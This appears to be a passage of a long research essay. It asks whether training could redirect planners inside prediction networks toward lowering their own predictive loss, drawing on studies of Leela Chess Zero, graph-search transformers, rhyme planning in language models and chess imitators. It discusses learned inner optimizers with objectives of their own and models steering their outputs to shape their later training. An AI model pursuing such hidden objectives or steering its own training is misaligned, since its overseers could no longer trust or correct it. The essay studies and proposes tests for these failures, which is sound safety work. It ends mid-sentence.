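### When models train on their own text

The assumption of fixed text weakens when models train on text that models wrote, as some already do. Most of the InstructGPT models in the steering experiment were trained partly on model-written samples that human raters had given the top score. In 2023, janus predicted that models would write or influence a growing share of pre-training data. The post containing this prediction is an example, since GPT-4 wrote most of it under janus's direction.

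Learning from such text doesn't by itself reward steering. In the InstructGPT case, people chose the samples for quality, and the training then treated them like any other text. When a new model learns from web pages that an older model wrote, no gradient flows back to the older model. Steering would pay only if training gave a model credit for how predictable its own output had made later text, or if developers kept whichever models had produced the most predictable data. (Reinforcement learning does give credit through a model's own samples, but usually for results rather than for predictability.)

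janus has another worry, that larger models notice when they are generating text and not predicting existing text, because generated text drifts away from anything in the training data. A long-run loss optimizer would need to notice this to know that steering was possible. In the comments, one reader was sceptical that a plain model would ever do so unprompted, and asked for a reproducible experiment. janus replied that many users had seen it and that a research group was working on measurements.

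Models that learn from their own text can also become more predictable without steering. A network at the fork could repeatedly generate ten continuations and train until its probabilities match those ten. If it starts at 0.6 for A, it might draw seven As and move to 0.7, or five and move to 0.5. The average change is zero, but eventually it will draw ten of the same token and never produce the other again. It ends on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.4, even though B leads to the harder text. A network that was steering would end on A far more often.

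## Is the reuse within reach of gradient descent?

A predictor could lower its loss by examining the lines of a chess game that reveal most about White's next move, but only a finished network would get that benefit. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each based on what lowers the loss at the current weights, so it can miss a better network if the intermediate changes don't lower the loss.

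### What would have to change inside a transformer

TreeQN, a reinforcement learning system, is a network designed to plan. It estimates how much reward each action will bring by running a tree search over its own internal representation of future states. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.) uses TreeQN to illustrate what an optimizer inside a network might look like, and suggests that training could produce a similar algorithm in a network that nobody designed to plan.

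Training can redirect such a planner only if the planner has an objective that training can replace. If one part of the planner evaluates White's prospects and another uses the result to choose between lines, training could feed something else into the second part. But if the planner is a set of habits, such as looking first at captures of undefended pieces, no single part represents White's wish to win, so training has no objective to replace.

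The network would also have to replace White's prospects with an estimate of how much examining a line would reduce its uncertainty about White's move. It can't use the loss on the token it is predicting, because the training program calculates that loss afterwards, outside the network.

That estimate has to form before the planner's layers, because a transformer passes each token through its layers once, in order. If the planner occupies layers 9 to 16 of 24, an estimate that forms in layer 20 comes too late. The planner can't use it at the next token either, since layer 9 can read only what layer 8 produced for earlier tokens. So before the planning starts, the network would need a rough forecast of White's move and an estimate of which lines would improve that forecast. It would also need enough layers to run the search and turn the result into probabilities.

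Finally, there has to be a series of small weight changes that each lower the loss. Suppose the network can check whether Black could take the queen, which would save 0.148 nats, or whether the knight sacrifice wins, which would save 0.0006. Judged by White's prospects, the planner scores the queen check at 0.4 and the knight check at 0.9. Now let training mix in a second score for how informative each check is, 1 for the queen check and 0 for the knight check, with weight ε:

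queen check's lead = (1 − ε)(0.4 − 0.9) + ε(1 − 0) = −0.5 + 1.5ε

If the planner runs only the check with the higher score, the loss stays flat until ε passes 1/3, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never starts to raise ε. But suppose the network divides its effort between the checks by softmax, as attention does, and each check reduces the loss in proportion to the effort it gets. The queen check then starts with 38% of the effort, and raising ε lowers the loss immediately, at a rate of 0.052 nats per unit of ε.

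This assumes the network already computes the second score. If it doesn't, increasing ε achieves nothing, and while ε is zero, no gradient reaches the part that would compute the score.

A toy calculation illustrates how serious this is. Suppose two parts lower the loss by the product of their strengths, so that each part's gradient equals the other's strength. With a step size of 0.1, the parts take about 50 steps to reach full strength, 1, if they both start at 0.01, and about 100 if they start at 0.0001. If the loss instead falls by the product of three parts' strengths, the same starting points require about 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

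Real networks don't divide so neatly into parts, but the calculation shows why reuse might be easier than building a search from scratch. A network that already has a planner and uses its results lacks only the new score and its connection to the planner. Without a planner, many more parts must be in place before any of them lowers the loss.

### Can a network afford to search?

Gradient descent can reuse a planner only if the predictor already contains one, and Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, doubts that it usually would. He is responding to an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training tends to favour compact algorithms, and that a search is a compact version of the behaviour it produces. The weights store a way to find a good move instead of storing one for every position.

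Vendrov replies that compactness matters mostly to human programmers. When computing time doesn't matter, the shortest program for a task is usually some kind of search. (His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order.) Gradient descent has to work within fixed limits, which he illustrates with 50 consecutive steps, 100 million multiply-adds per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search would take computation and memory that the network could have used for better rules of thumb.

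For example, if every chess position has 30 legal moves, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to play the next four moves. Vendrov's total budget is 5 billion multiply-adds. If evaluating a position takes a million of them, the network can evaluate only 5,000 positions.

John Wentworth, whose version of the compactness argument Vendrov quotes, replied that enumerating every possibility is just the crudest way to search. He defines general search as a process that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that does well on it. Efficient methods reuse the results of earlier subsearches or use heuristics that work across many problems. He added that people working on hard problems think mostly about subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and much less about particular solutions.

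Chess engines support his point. Alpha–beta pruning skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, and it finds the same best move as full enumeration. In the best case it evaluates 1,799 of the 810,000 positions, which is well within the budget.

Vendrov answered that someone who weighs a few dozen possibilities is doing little search. He sees search as a matter of degree, with algorithms that evaluate millions of candidates at one end and a thermostat at the other. Another commenter complained that Wentworth's definition seemed to cover every way of solving problems, even lookup tables.

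This dispute is partly about what "search" means, but Wentworth's sense is the one that matters for redirection. Redirection needs an objective that can be replaced, and a solver that takes its objective as an input has one, however few candidates it examines.

The limit on consecutive steps in Vendrov's budget still makes efficient search difficult, though. Alpha–beta pruning, for example, saves work by using the result of one line to decide whether to examine the next. A transformer can't easily use methods like this with so few steps in a row.

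Vendrov allows that training might select for search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving random mazes. His argument also doesn't cover systems, such as thermostats, that pursue a target without comparing many candidates. And he thinks evolution favoured compact designs more strongly than training does, because the designs had to fit into a genome.

The appeal to simplicity is shaky. Joe Carlsmith finds that similar arguments about deceptive models are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how training selects for it. Hubinger defines it as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm that the weights carry out, but the predictive loss doesn't penalize that length.

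A commenter under Vendrov's post suggested an indirect connection, which is that simple behaviours may correspond to more settings of the weights, so training from random weights would be more likely to produce a simple behaviour. Someone replied with the example of a network made of a single square matrix. Some matrices give the same output for different inputs, which is simpler behaviour, but a random matrix almost never does this. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about the network.

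The goal of predicting well is simple to encode, but redirection depends more on whether each step towards it lowers the loss.

### Shallow paths and the logit lens

The comments under Scherlis's post, *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs*, include a similar debate about transformers. One commenter argued that a network that simulates a world still has to find the relevant part of its simulation and put it into words, and that this might take general-purpose search. Another cited the logit lens, which applies a network's final output step to its intermediate layers. The lens shows that these layers are only one linear transformation away from a prediction, which leaves little room for a search between simulating the world and producing the words.

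One critic replied that this only moves the problem back, because each layer might both advance the simulation and work out what it implies for the next token. But the critic conceded that current language models probably can't run a general-purpose search at that point.

The commenter who compared language models to a fuzzy lookup table based the comparison on how transformers pass information along. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so information can go through a layer or around it. With 24 layers there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, routes, and only one goes through every layer. On this view, a network is a collection of mostly shallow paths working in parallel, and any elaborate step between a pattern and its prediction would need many copies, even within a single layer. If planning were spread out this way, training would have to change many small planners instead of redirecting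 a central one.

This commenter also noted that transformers had been the leading design for more than five years, and took this as a sign that powerful thinking may not need general-purpose search. The opponent expected stronger architectures to support search and bring its dangers, but also saw some appeal in a middle position, in which the shallow patterns include planning heuristics general enough to produce new inferences over many steps.

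The logit lens is weak evidence against imitated planning. It shows how easily we can read a prediction from a layer, but not how the network arrived at that prediction. A short search for White's best move could finish within a few layers and add its result to the running total. The lens would then show only that the prediction had improved.

The commenter who gave a 75% chance that training doesn't tend towards agent-like mesa-optimizers in GPT-style models still thinks training could tend towards them in some architectures, since evolution produced such agents in humans. But the commenter expects training to behave differently under conditions very different from evolution's.

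### A search that training misses

Experiments on finding paths through graphs test whether a network trained on prediction learns to search at all. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a puzzle that is easy to solve with a little look-ahead. Several paths of equal length lead away from a central node, and one of them ends at the goal. The network reads a list of all the connections, followed by the start and the goal, and must write the path between them.

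For example, suppose one path runs from 7 to 3 to 12 to 9, and another runs from 7 to 5 to 20 to 14. The connections appear in random order, the start is 7, and the goal is 14. The correct answer is 7, 5, 20, 14. At 7, the network has to choose between 3 and 5, which it can do by working backwards from the goal. The node before 14 is 20, and the node before 20 is 5, which is connected to the start.

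Teacher forcing offers a shortcut. When the network predicts the node after 5, it is given the correct answer up to 5, so it only has to find the connection that begins with 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer. The cheat lets the network predict every node after 5 perfectly, but it doesn't help with the choice between 3 and 5, because two connections begin with 7.

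Training gets stuck once the network has learned the cheat. It then guesses at the fork, with a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats there and zero everywhere else. The later nodes no longer produce any gradient, so the network can learn to trace the path only from the loss at the fork, and tracing part of the path doesn't reduce that loss. A network that traces 14 back to 20 and no further still can't tell whether to choose 3 or 5.

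*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that three models did no better than chance on new graphs of the same kind they had trained on, even with two paths of length five. Two were transformers, a fine-tuned GPT-2 and a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch. The third was Mamba, a newer design that reads text by updating a running state.

This failure differs from the familiar problem of errors building up as a model generates text. If each token has an independent 1% chance of error, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, such a model may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks the model's output and backtracks could recover it. On the path puzzle, the network never learns the right first step, so there is no plan for such a program to recover.

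The puzzle itself isn't hard, since a network that wrote the path backwards from the goal could find every node by a simple lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried training the network to predict several future tokens without seeing the correct answer so far, which removes the cheat. This worked in some settings, so the network probably had the capacity to solve the puzzle, and ordinary training failed to use it.

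A year later, *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) reported that next-token predictors still did poorly on the puzzle, which it used to test other ways of training networks to predict several tokens at once.

### When the data do teach search

The shortcut depends on seeing part of the answer. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) removed the shortcut by asking for only one token, the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They trained small six-layer transformers on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes each, and measured difficulty by how many steps ahead the network had to look to tell the right path from the others.

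The results depended heavily on the training data. In randomly generated graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away, and longer searches were exponentially rarer. A network trained on these graphs did poorly when it had to look five steps ahead, although its training data included some such cases. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced set in which every look-ahead distance was equally common and shortcuts didn't work. A network trained on the full balanced set was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tested. A network trained only on distances up to 12 also solved graphs with distances of 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

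To find out what the successful networks had learned, the researchers altered individual attention weights and inputs and traced which changes affected the answer. For every node, the network keeps a set of other nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 is reachable from 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The number of nodes covered can therefore grow exponentially with the number of layers. The method suits a transformer because each layer does all its merging in parallel.

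This shows that gradient descent on predictive loss can produce a real search procedure, even one whose goal can be changed because it is part of the input. But the goal can only be a node. Making the procedure select by predictive loss would require a new criterion as well as a new input.

The networks also found it harder to learn to search larger graphs, and adding parameters didn't solve the problem. Letting them write out their search step by step made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues conclude that standard training probably won't give future transformers robust search. These small networks had practically unlimited training data designed to teach search, and ordinary text doesn't provide such data.

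Ordinary text probably resembles the random graphs more than the balanced set, since most words need little look-ahead, as when a network chooses "an" because "accountant" is coming. If so, a language model is more likely to learn many short look-aheads than one deep planner.

Later work makes the picture more precise. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that decide whether two nodes are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this exactly when the longest shortest path in the graph, its diameter, is at most 3^L. Two layers can handle a diameter of 9, and three can handle 27. (Earlier theory, which *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) cites, had also found that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's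 size.)

What the network learns depends on how many of the training graphs fit within this limit. Those that fit push it towards the exact algorithm, while larger ones push it towards a heuristic based on how many connections each node has. When Ye and colleagues kept the training graphs within the limit, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact algorithm. So failure to learn search is partly due to the training data, which developers can change.

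The most plausible form of redirection, choosing lines by how much they reveal, helps most when White searches for longer than the network can. But if the result for graphs carries over to chess, a network trained mostly on searches beyond its capacity will tend to learn heuristics instead, leaving no search to redirect. Redirection may therefore be most likely when the training data has many short plans, from which the network can learn to search, and some long ones, on which searching selectively lowers its loss.

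Recurrent-depth models, which run the same block of layers several times before each prediction, could make the reuse easier to learn. If the diameter they can handle tripled with each layer, as in Ye and colleagues' result, a block of two layers run four times could handle a diameter of 3⁸ = 6,561. The repetition would also remove the timing problem, because an estimate that formed late in one pass could guide the planner in the next. As in other recurrent networks, a single change to the weights would affect every pass.

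Saparov and colleagues' networks ran each layer only once, so their failures are weak evidence about this design. Mamba's failure on the path puzzle is also inconclusive, because Mamba repeats its computation from token to token rather than from layer to layer.

### No incentive or no path

Saying that training won't produce a structure can mean that the structure wouldn't lower the loss, or that it would but gradient descent can't reach it. Under teacher forcing, a predictor has no incentive to steer towards easier text, because doing so raises the total loss. In the path puzzle, a search would lower the loss by 0.693 nats per example, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

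*Against Boltzmann mesaoptimizers* warns against treating a possible structure as a likely one. The title refers to Boltzmann brains, brains that random motions of matter could assemble. They are physically possible, but nobody expects to see one. The author is practically certain that training can produce a component that solves least-squares problems, as von Oswald and colleagues' networks seem to do. The author is also fairly sure that some setting of the weights in an extremely large network would give an agent that could influence its own training. The open question is how far gradient descent would have to move the weights from those of a plain predictor to reach such an agent, and how strongly training would have to push them in that direction.

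Researchers could separate the two explanations by building a small redirected predictor by hand, or training one with extra signals, and then measuring its ordinary predictive loss. If the loss is no lower than that of a similar network that only imitates planners, there is no incentive for redirection. If it is lower, they could remove any extra signals and continue with ordinary training. If the network then kept its redirected search, but networks trained in the usual way never acquired one, that would show that only a path to redirection was missing.

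A missing incentive is more reassuring than a missing path because it follows from the loss and the data, so it holds for any architecture. A path can open up when developers change the architecture, the mix of training examples or the number of tokens predicted at once, and they have good reasons to make these changes, which could help networks solve harder problems.

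## What planning has been found inside trained networks?

Small transformers can learn to search a graph when researchers design the training data for this. Researchers have also found signs of planning in networks that nobody trained to plan, including a chess engine and several language models. To tell whether any of these networks contains a planner redirected toward lowering predictive loss, we need to know whether the network learned to predict a planner, whether it represents future steps, and what criterion it uses to choose among them.

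### A network trained to predict a search

The most direct case is Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. For each position, the network gives a probability to every legal move and estimates who will win. A tree search outside the network uses the probabilities to decide which lines to explore and the estimates to judge the positions it reaches. The search visits promising moves more often, and the engine plays the most visited move.

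Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Their version had learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the training target for each position is the share of visits each move received, and that the loss is cross-entropy. So the network's loss is lowest when its probabilities match those shares.

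So Leela's network is a predictor, and the planner it models is a tree search. That search can examine far more positions than the network can in one pass through its 15 layers. This is the situation in which the network would gain most from examining only the lines that reveal most about the planner's choice. (The same layers also feed a second output, which predicts who will win, so any look-ahead inside the network may serve that prediction too.)

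The network plays well even without the search. A slightly smaller version has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

To find positions that are hard to solve by rules of thumb, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a much weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on the square g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

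Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can study what the network stores at each square. They used activation patching. They ran the network once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered board where the winning move no longer works. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced the activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered board.

The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%. This comparison leaves out the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered.

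An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting just that connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero.

Other heads attend to the squares that a particular piece could reach. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In each puzzle, they took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from reading that move's destination. In the knight puzzle, this would stop the network from using what a rook on h4 could attack. The block reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles longer than three moves.

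Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination from the network's activity. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights was right only 15% of the time, so the first probe's accuracy depended at least partly on what Leela had learned in training.

### Look-ahead or long patterns?

These results show that the network uses information about future moves, but not how. In AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner says that there was practically no effect in some of the puzzles. Removing the direction found by the probe often harms the network's play, but so do random changes. The researchers also haven't shown that adding such a direction makes the network choose a different move, which would be much stronger evidence of a plan.

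The effects were weaker when Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. In 83% of the selected puzzles, both moves land on the same square, usually because White sacrifices a piece and Black captures it. The network may have parts that specialize in sacrifices.

A commenter on Jenner's post about the paper, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggested that Leela recognizes patterns that span several moves. For example, the network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Matching this pattern would require information about h4, so patching that square would disrupt the network even if it never worked through the moves.

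Later work makes a simple version of this explanation less likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted the seventh move's destination better than chance, though not accurately. The attention head in layer 12 seemed to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that the network can reuse the same mechanism at different points in a sequence of moves.

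Cruz also tested whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested in their paper. He used 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. When he disrupted the third move of one line, Leela often became more likely to choose the first move of the other. Jenner had seen something similar in a few unpublished examples with two routes to checkmate. Blocking one route left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, and blocking both lowered it.

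Leela seems to compare future lines in some positions, which is search in the broad sense. But Cruz found that different heads matter in different kinds of position, and that the network seems to handle lines ending in checkmate separately. He concludes that he can't tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that combined many reusable patterns could produce all of these results.

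### What decides Leela's move

In the post, Jenner says it is quite unlikely that Leela contains a search that could be given a new goal. He expects any search in the network to be specific to chess and full of rules of thumb, and notes that it might not represent the goal of winning anywhere. In that case, training would have no objective to replace.

A study of a newer Leela network supports this picture. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the network's layers with small components called features, then measured how switching off each feature changed the probability of a move. Many of the features respond to something recognizable, such as an enemy knight or a square from which the queen could give check.

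The 100 features with the most influence on each of Leela's top two moves in a position had little overlap. On average, the two moves shared about 13 features, or 7.05% of the two sets combined. The network therefore evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. This doesn't necessarily mean that it searches, because its output layer calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends.

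In one of their examples, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers found a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook. Activating it at h7 lowered the probability of the queen move to 9.3%. Switching off the feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 90.6%.

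Looking one move ahead would have revealed this checkmate, so a thorough search for White's victory can't explain the network's choice. The features that affected the choice concern threats, captures and defended squares. Lin and colleagues also identified features that respond when the network predicts a win or a loss, but they didn't show that these features select between lines of play. Their list of interpreted features isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include one for the uncertainty of the network's prediction.

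Sandmann and colleagues applied a version of the logit lens to Leela and found puzzles that an intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. They kept only difficult positions whose later moves Leela does find, which left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and cutting the connection in layer 12 still made the correct move less likely.

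The correct line in 87.3% of these puzzles involves a sacrifice, but the network usually chooses a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how much each layer's preferred moves improved factors such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that late layers increasingly favour safe play. To test whether this preference caused the errors, they changed the activity in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

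That is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes, but this preference probably isn't the whole explanation. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in a general set that no layer had solved before. Chess puzzles reward aggressive moves, so some of the improvement may come from making the network more aggressive rather than from letting it play solutions it had already found.

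To rule out the possibility that Leela was correctly predicting a search that also favored safe moves, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. In one example, the network gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8%. If the search gave that move the average share of visits, that move's term in the loss would be 2.65 nats, compared with 0.07 if the network had matched the search.

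This counts against the idea that Leela's output comes from a successful search for low predictive loss, because the network contained information that would have improved its prediction and its last layers overrode it. But the evidence is limited. These positions probably never occurred in training, and a preference for safe moves may well have lowered the loss on the positions that did. A loss optimizer could also make this mistake if it wrongly predicted that the search it was trained to imitate would prefer the safe move.

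Leela's look-ahead is still the best example of imitated planning in a network trained for practical use. But the search it learned from is so strong that the planner's goal of finding White's best move is hard to separate from the predictor's goal of predicting the search. When nearly all the search's visits go to the winning move, examining the winning line is useful for both. The puzzles that make look-ahead easiest to detect therefore provide little evidence about which goal determines the lines the network examines.

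### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Poets often plan, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and still make sense. A language model that learned from their poems could plan for the same reason. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. (Developers train commercial assistants to do more than predict text, so this is a less direct test of pure prediction than Leela.)

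In one test, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a version of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it add a rhyming line. Before the model wrote the first word of that line, it represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. They report that these candidates then shaped how it wrote the rest of the line.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which a model writes one token at a time and chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line. Under the paper's definition, a model is planning only if a representation of the future word is active earlier in the text and influences the tokens that lead up to that word.

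Anticipating the rhyme helps a model predict the words before it, just as anticipating "accountant" helps it choose "an". "Rabbit" and "habit" are candidates because they rhyme with "grab it" and fit the poem. A poet would consider them for the same reasons, so this is imitated planning. A long-run loss optimizer would instead favour whichever ending made the line easiest to predict, even if few poets would choose it. The rhyme result gives no evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, but the experiment wasn't designed to test for it.

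Newer studies disagree about how common this kind of planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents something about the rhyme at the end of the first line. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose words in the second line that lead to the rhyme. The paper requires evidence of both stages to count a model as planning, and reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

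Hanna and Ameisen found only the first stage in the Qwen-3 models. When they altered the models' internal activity to favour a different rhyme, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters tended to end the line with it. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but this doesn't establish a complete plan, because those words might have changed without setting up the new rhyme.

To check, Hanna and Ameisen gave the same model the altered line without its last word, and did not alter the model's activity. If the words in the middle of the line had set up the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to finish with it. Instead, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They had used only couplets that the models originally rhymed correctly, which inflates this number. The original rhyme also still fit the first line, so a good predictor had a reason to return to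 it. Even so, the result is evidence against strong backward planning in these models.

Model size also seems to matter. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the second rhyming word from activity at different points in a couplet. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the line break held clearly more information about the rhyme than later positions. In the smaller models of both families (up to 8 billion parameters), the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls these representations "planning-compatible", and this caution is appropriate. A probe could find the sound of the coming rhyme at the line break simply because the model still represents the first line's last word.

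Even where a model clearly plans for a rhyme, researchers have changed only which rhyme it aims at, much as the graph-searching transformers could take a different node as their goal. Redirecting that planning toward lower predictive loss would require the model to select words by how much they lower its loss, rather than by rhyme and sense.

### Planning without a planner to imitate

Networks can also learn to plan without a planner to copy. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

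*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without being given an explicit model of how its actions change the board. The researchers used probes to find concepts in the network's activity that are useful for planning, then traced how it formed plans. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. Jenner and colleagues have no comparable result for the moves their probe found in Leela.

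The organization FAR.AI became interested in these networks as a way to study mesa-optimizers experimentally. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described work in progress with networks of this kind. They solve more puzzles if they can process the starting position several times before they act, although their training never included this extra time. He took this as a sign that they improve their plans step by step.

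The Sokoban network was trained on rewards for its own results, so it could learn to plan without first imitating planners, and it provides no evidence that training can redirect an imitated planner. It does show that finding a planner in a network isn't enough to tell where the planner came from, and that researchers can change a plan and predict the effect. To test what a planner is aimed at, researchers would need to know its training history and be able to change its plans in this way.

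### How to test what a search is aimed at

None of these studies shows a planner that selects by the network's own predictive loss. The closest result is the in-context optimizer that von Oswald and colleagues found, which reduces its error on items already in its context. That optimizer didn't develop from machinery for imitating planners.

A good test would use a network that predicts fallible human players. In the amateur's position, checking whether Black could take the queen helps a lot in predicting White's next move, but checking whether the knight sacrifice wins barely helps. If the network examines only the queen capture, that could be a sign of redirection, or the network might be copying the amateur, who examines that capture too.

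To distinguish a search guided by White's prospects from one guided by the predictor's loss on White's next move, researchers would need positions where White cares about a line that can't help predict that move. For example, suppose White is in check and has only one legal move. White may still want to know whether Black has a checkmate afterwards, but the answer can't change what White plays next. The first kind of search could examine the checkmate, but doing so wouldn't lower the loss that guides the second.

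The network should output only the probabilities for one move. Leela would be a poor choice because its look-ahead also helps predict who will win. A network that reads whole games might examine the checkmate for another reason, to help predict later moves.

Observation alone wouldn't settle the question, because a network could learn a fixed habit of skipping look-ahead when White has only one legal move. Intervening would be a stronger test. Researchers would look inside the network for an estimate of how good each line is for White and a separate estimate of how much examining that line would reveal about White's next move. They would then change one estimate at a time, keeping the board and weights the same, and use patching to measure which lines the network examines.

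| Change inside the network | Search by White's prospects | Search by predictive loss |
|---|---|---|
| The sacrifice looks better for White | Examines the sacrifice more | Little change |
| Examining the sacrifice seems more informative about White's move | Little change | Examines the sacrifice more |

Random changes of the same size would serve as a control. This control is especially important here because Jenner found that random changes can harm play as much as removing a probe's direction does.

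If only the second change redirected the search, that would be strong evidence that the search selects by predictive loss. To support the full claim that training redirected an existing search, researchers would also have to run the test on copies of the network saved at different points in training. An earlier copy should contain the same search machinery but respond to the first change. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't rule out that training built the loss-directed search from scratch.

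The same approach could identify a long-run loss optimizer. In the couplet, researchers could raise the model's estimate of how predictable the rest of the line would be after it chose "habit", without changing its estimate of how likely a poet is to choose that word. A faithful predictor should then give "habit" the same probability as before, while a long-run loss optimizer that expected its own output to determine the text should give it a higher one.

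The hardest part is finding the estimates. If researchers can't find an estimate of how informative a line is, the network may not have one, or their tools may have missed it. Garriga-Alonso's approach to studying goals in general would help distinguish these cases. He planned to build toy networks with a known representation of reward, check whether probes could find it, and then try the probes on more realistic networks. His first toy networks were easy to interpret but, he thought, unrealistic. To study redirection, researchers would build a toy network containing a planner that selects by predictive loss. If their method found that planner, its failure to find one in another network would be much stronger evidence that the other network lacks one.

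## Do imitators of planners copy their mistakes or improve on them?

Behaviour is easier to measure than the aim of a search inside a network. A network trained only to imitate weak chess players should play about as well as they do. Yet some imitators have outperformed those they imitated, which might suggest that they acquired aims of their own.

Redirection towards low predictive loss would make an imitator better at forecasting moves, including mistakes, but it wouldn't make the imitator play better. A single-step loss optimizer would still predict each of an amateur's moves as often as the amateur plays them, so a program that drew moves from its predictions would play like the amateur. When an imitator plays better than its sources, the cause is more likely to be how a program picks moves from its predictions, or something in the data.

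### Predicting blunders

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the original Maia, which predicts human moves at an adjustable skill level. Its successor, Maia-2, is a good test of whether imitators learn people's mistakes. Mistakes are harder to predict than good moves, because players try to avoid them and there are many ways to go wrong.

Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and the strongest original Maia network gave to the moves people actually played. Maia-2 tended to give those moves a higher probability, and its advantage was more pronounced for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves. Its average perplexity was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the older network. (A perplexity of 4 means as much uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely moves.)

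Maia-2's forecasts also change more smoothly with the player's rating. In 27% of positions, the probability it assigned to the correct move never fell as the rating rose. For the separate original Maia networks, this was true in only about 1% of positions.

Tang and colleagues also trained probes to read Stockfish's evaluation of the board from Maia-2's internal activity. The probes were more accurate before the layers that take the ratings into account than after them. After those layers, the probes were more accurate at higher ratings. Tang and colleagues suggest that these layers may be adjusting for human imperfection. This resembles the predictor with a sharp planner and a separate error model, although these results don't show that Maia-2 plans.

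All of this fits faithful prediction, and so it would also fit a single-step loss optimizer.

### Adding a search to an imitator

Imitators can also play worse than their sources. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, point out that the strongest original Maia network learned from players rated 1900–1999 but plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. Go programs that learned from masters' games have reached only mid-expert level. Jacob and colleagues tried to close the gap by adding a search outside the network that aims to maximize

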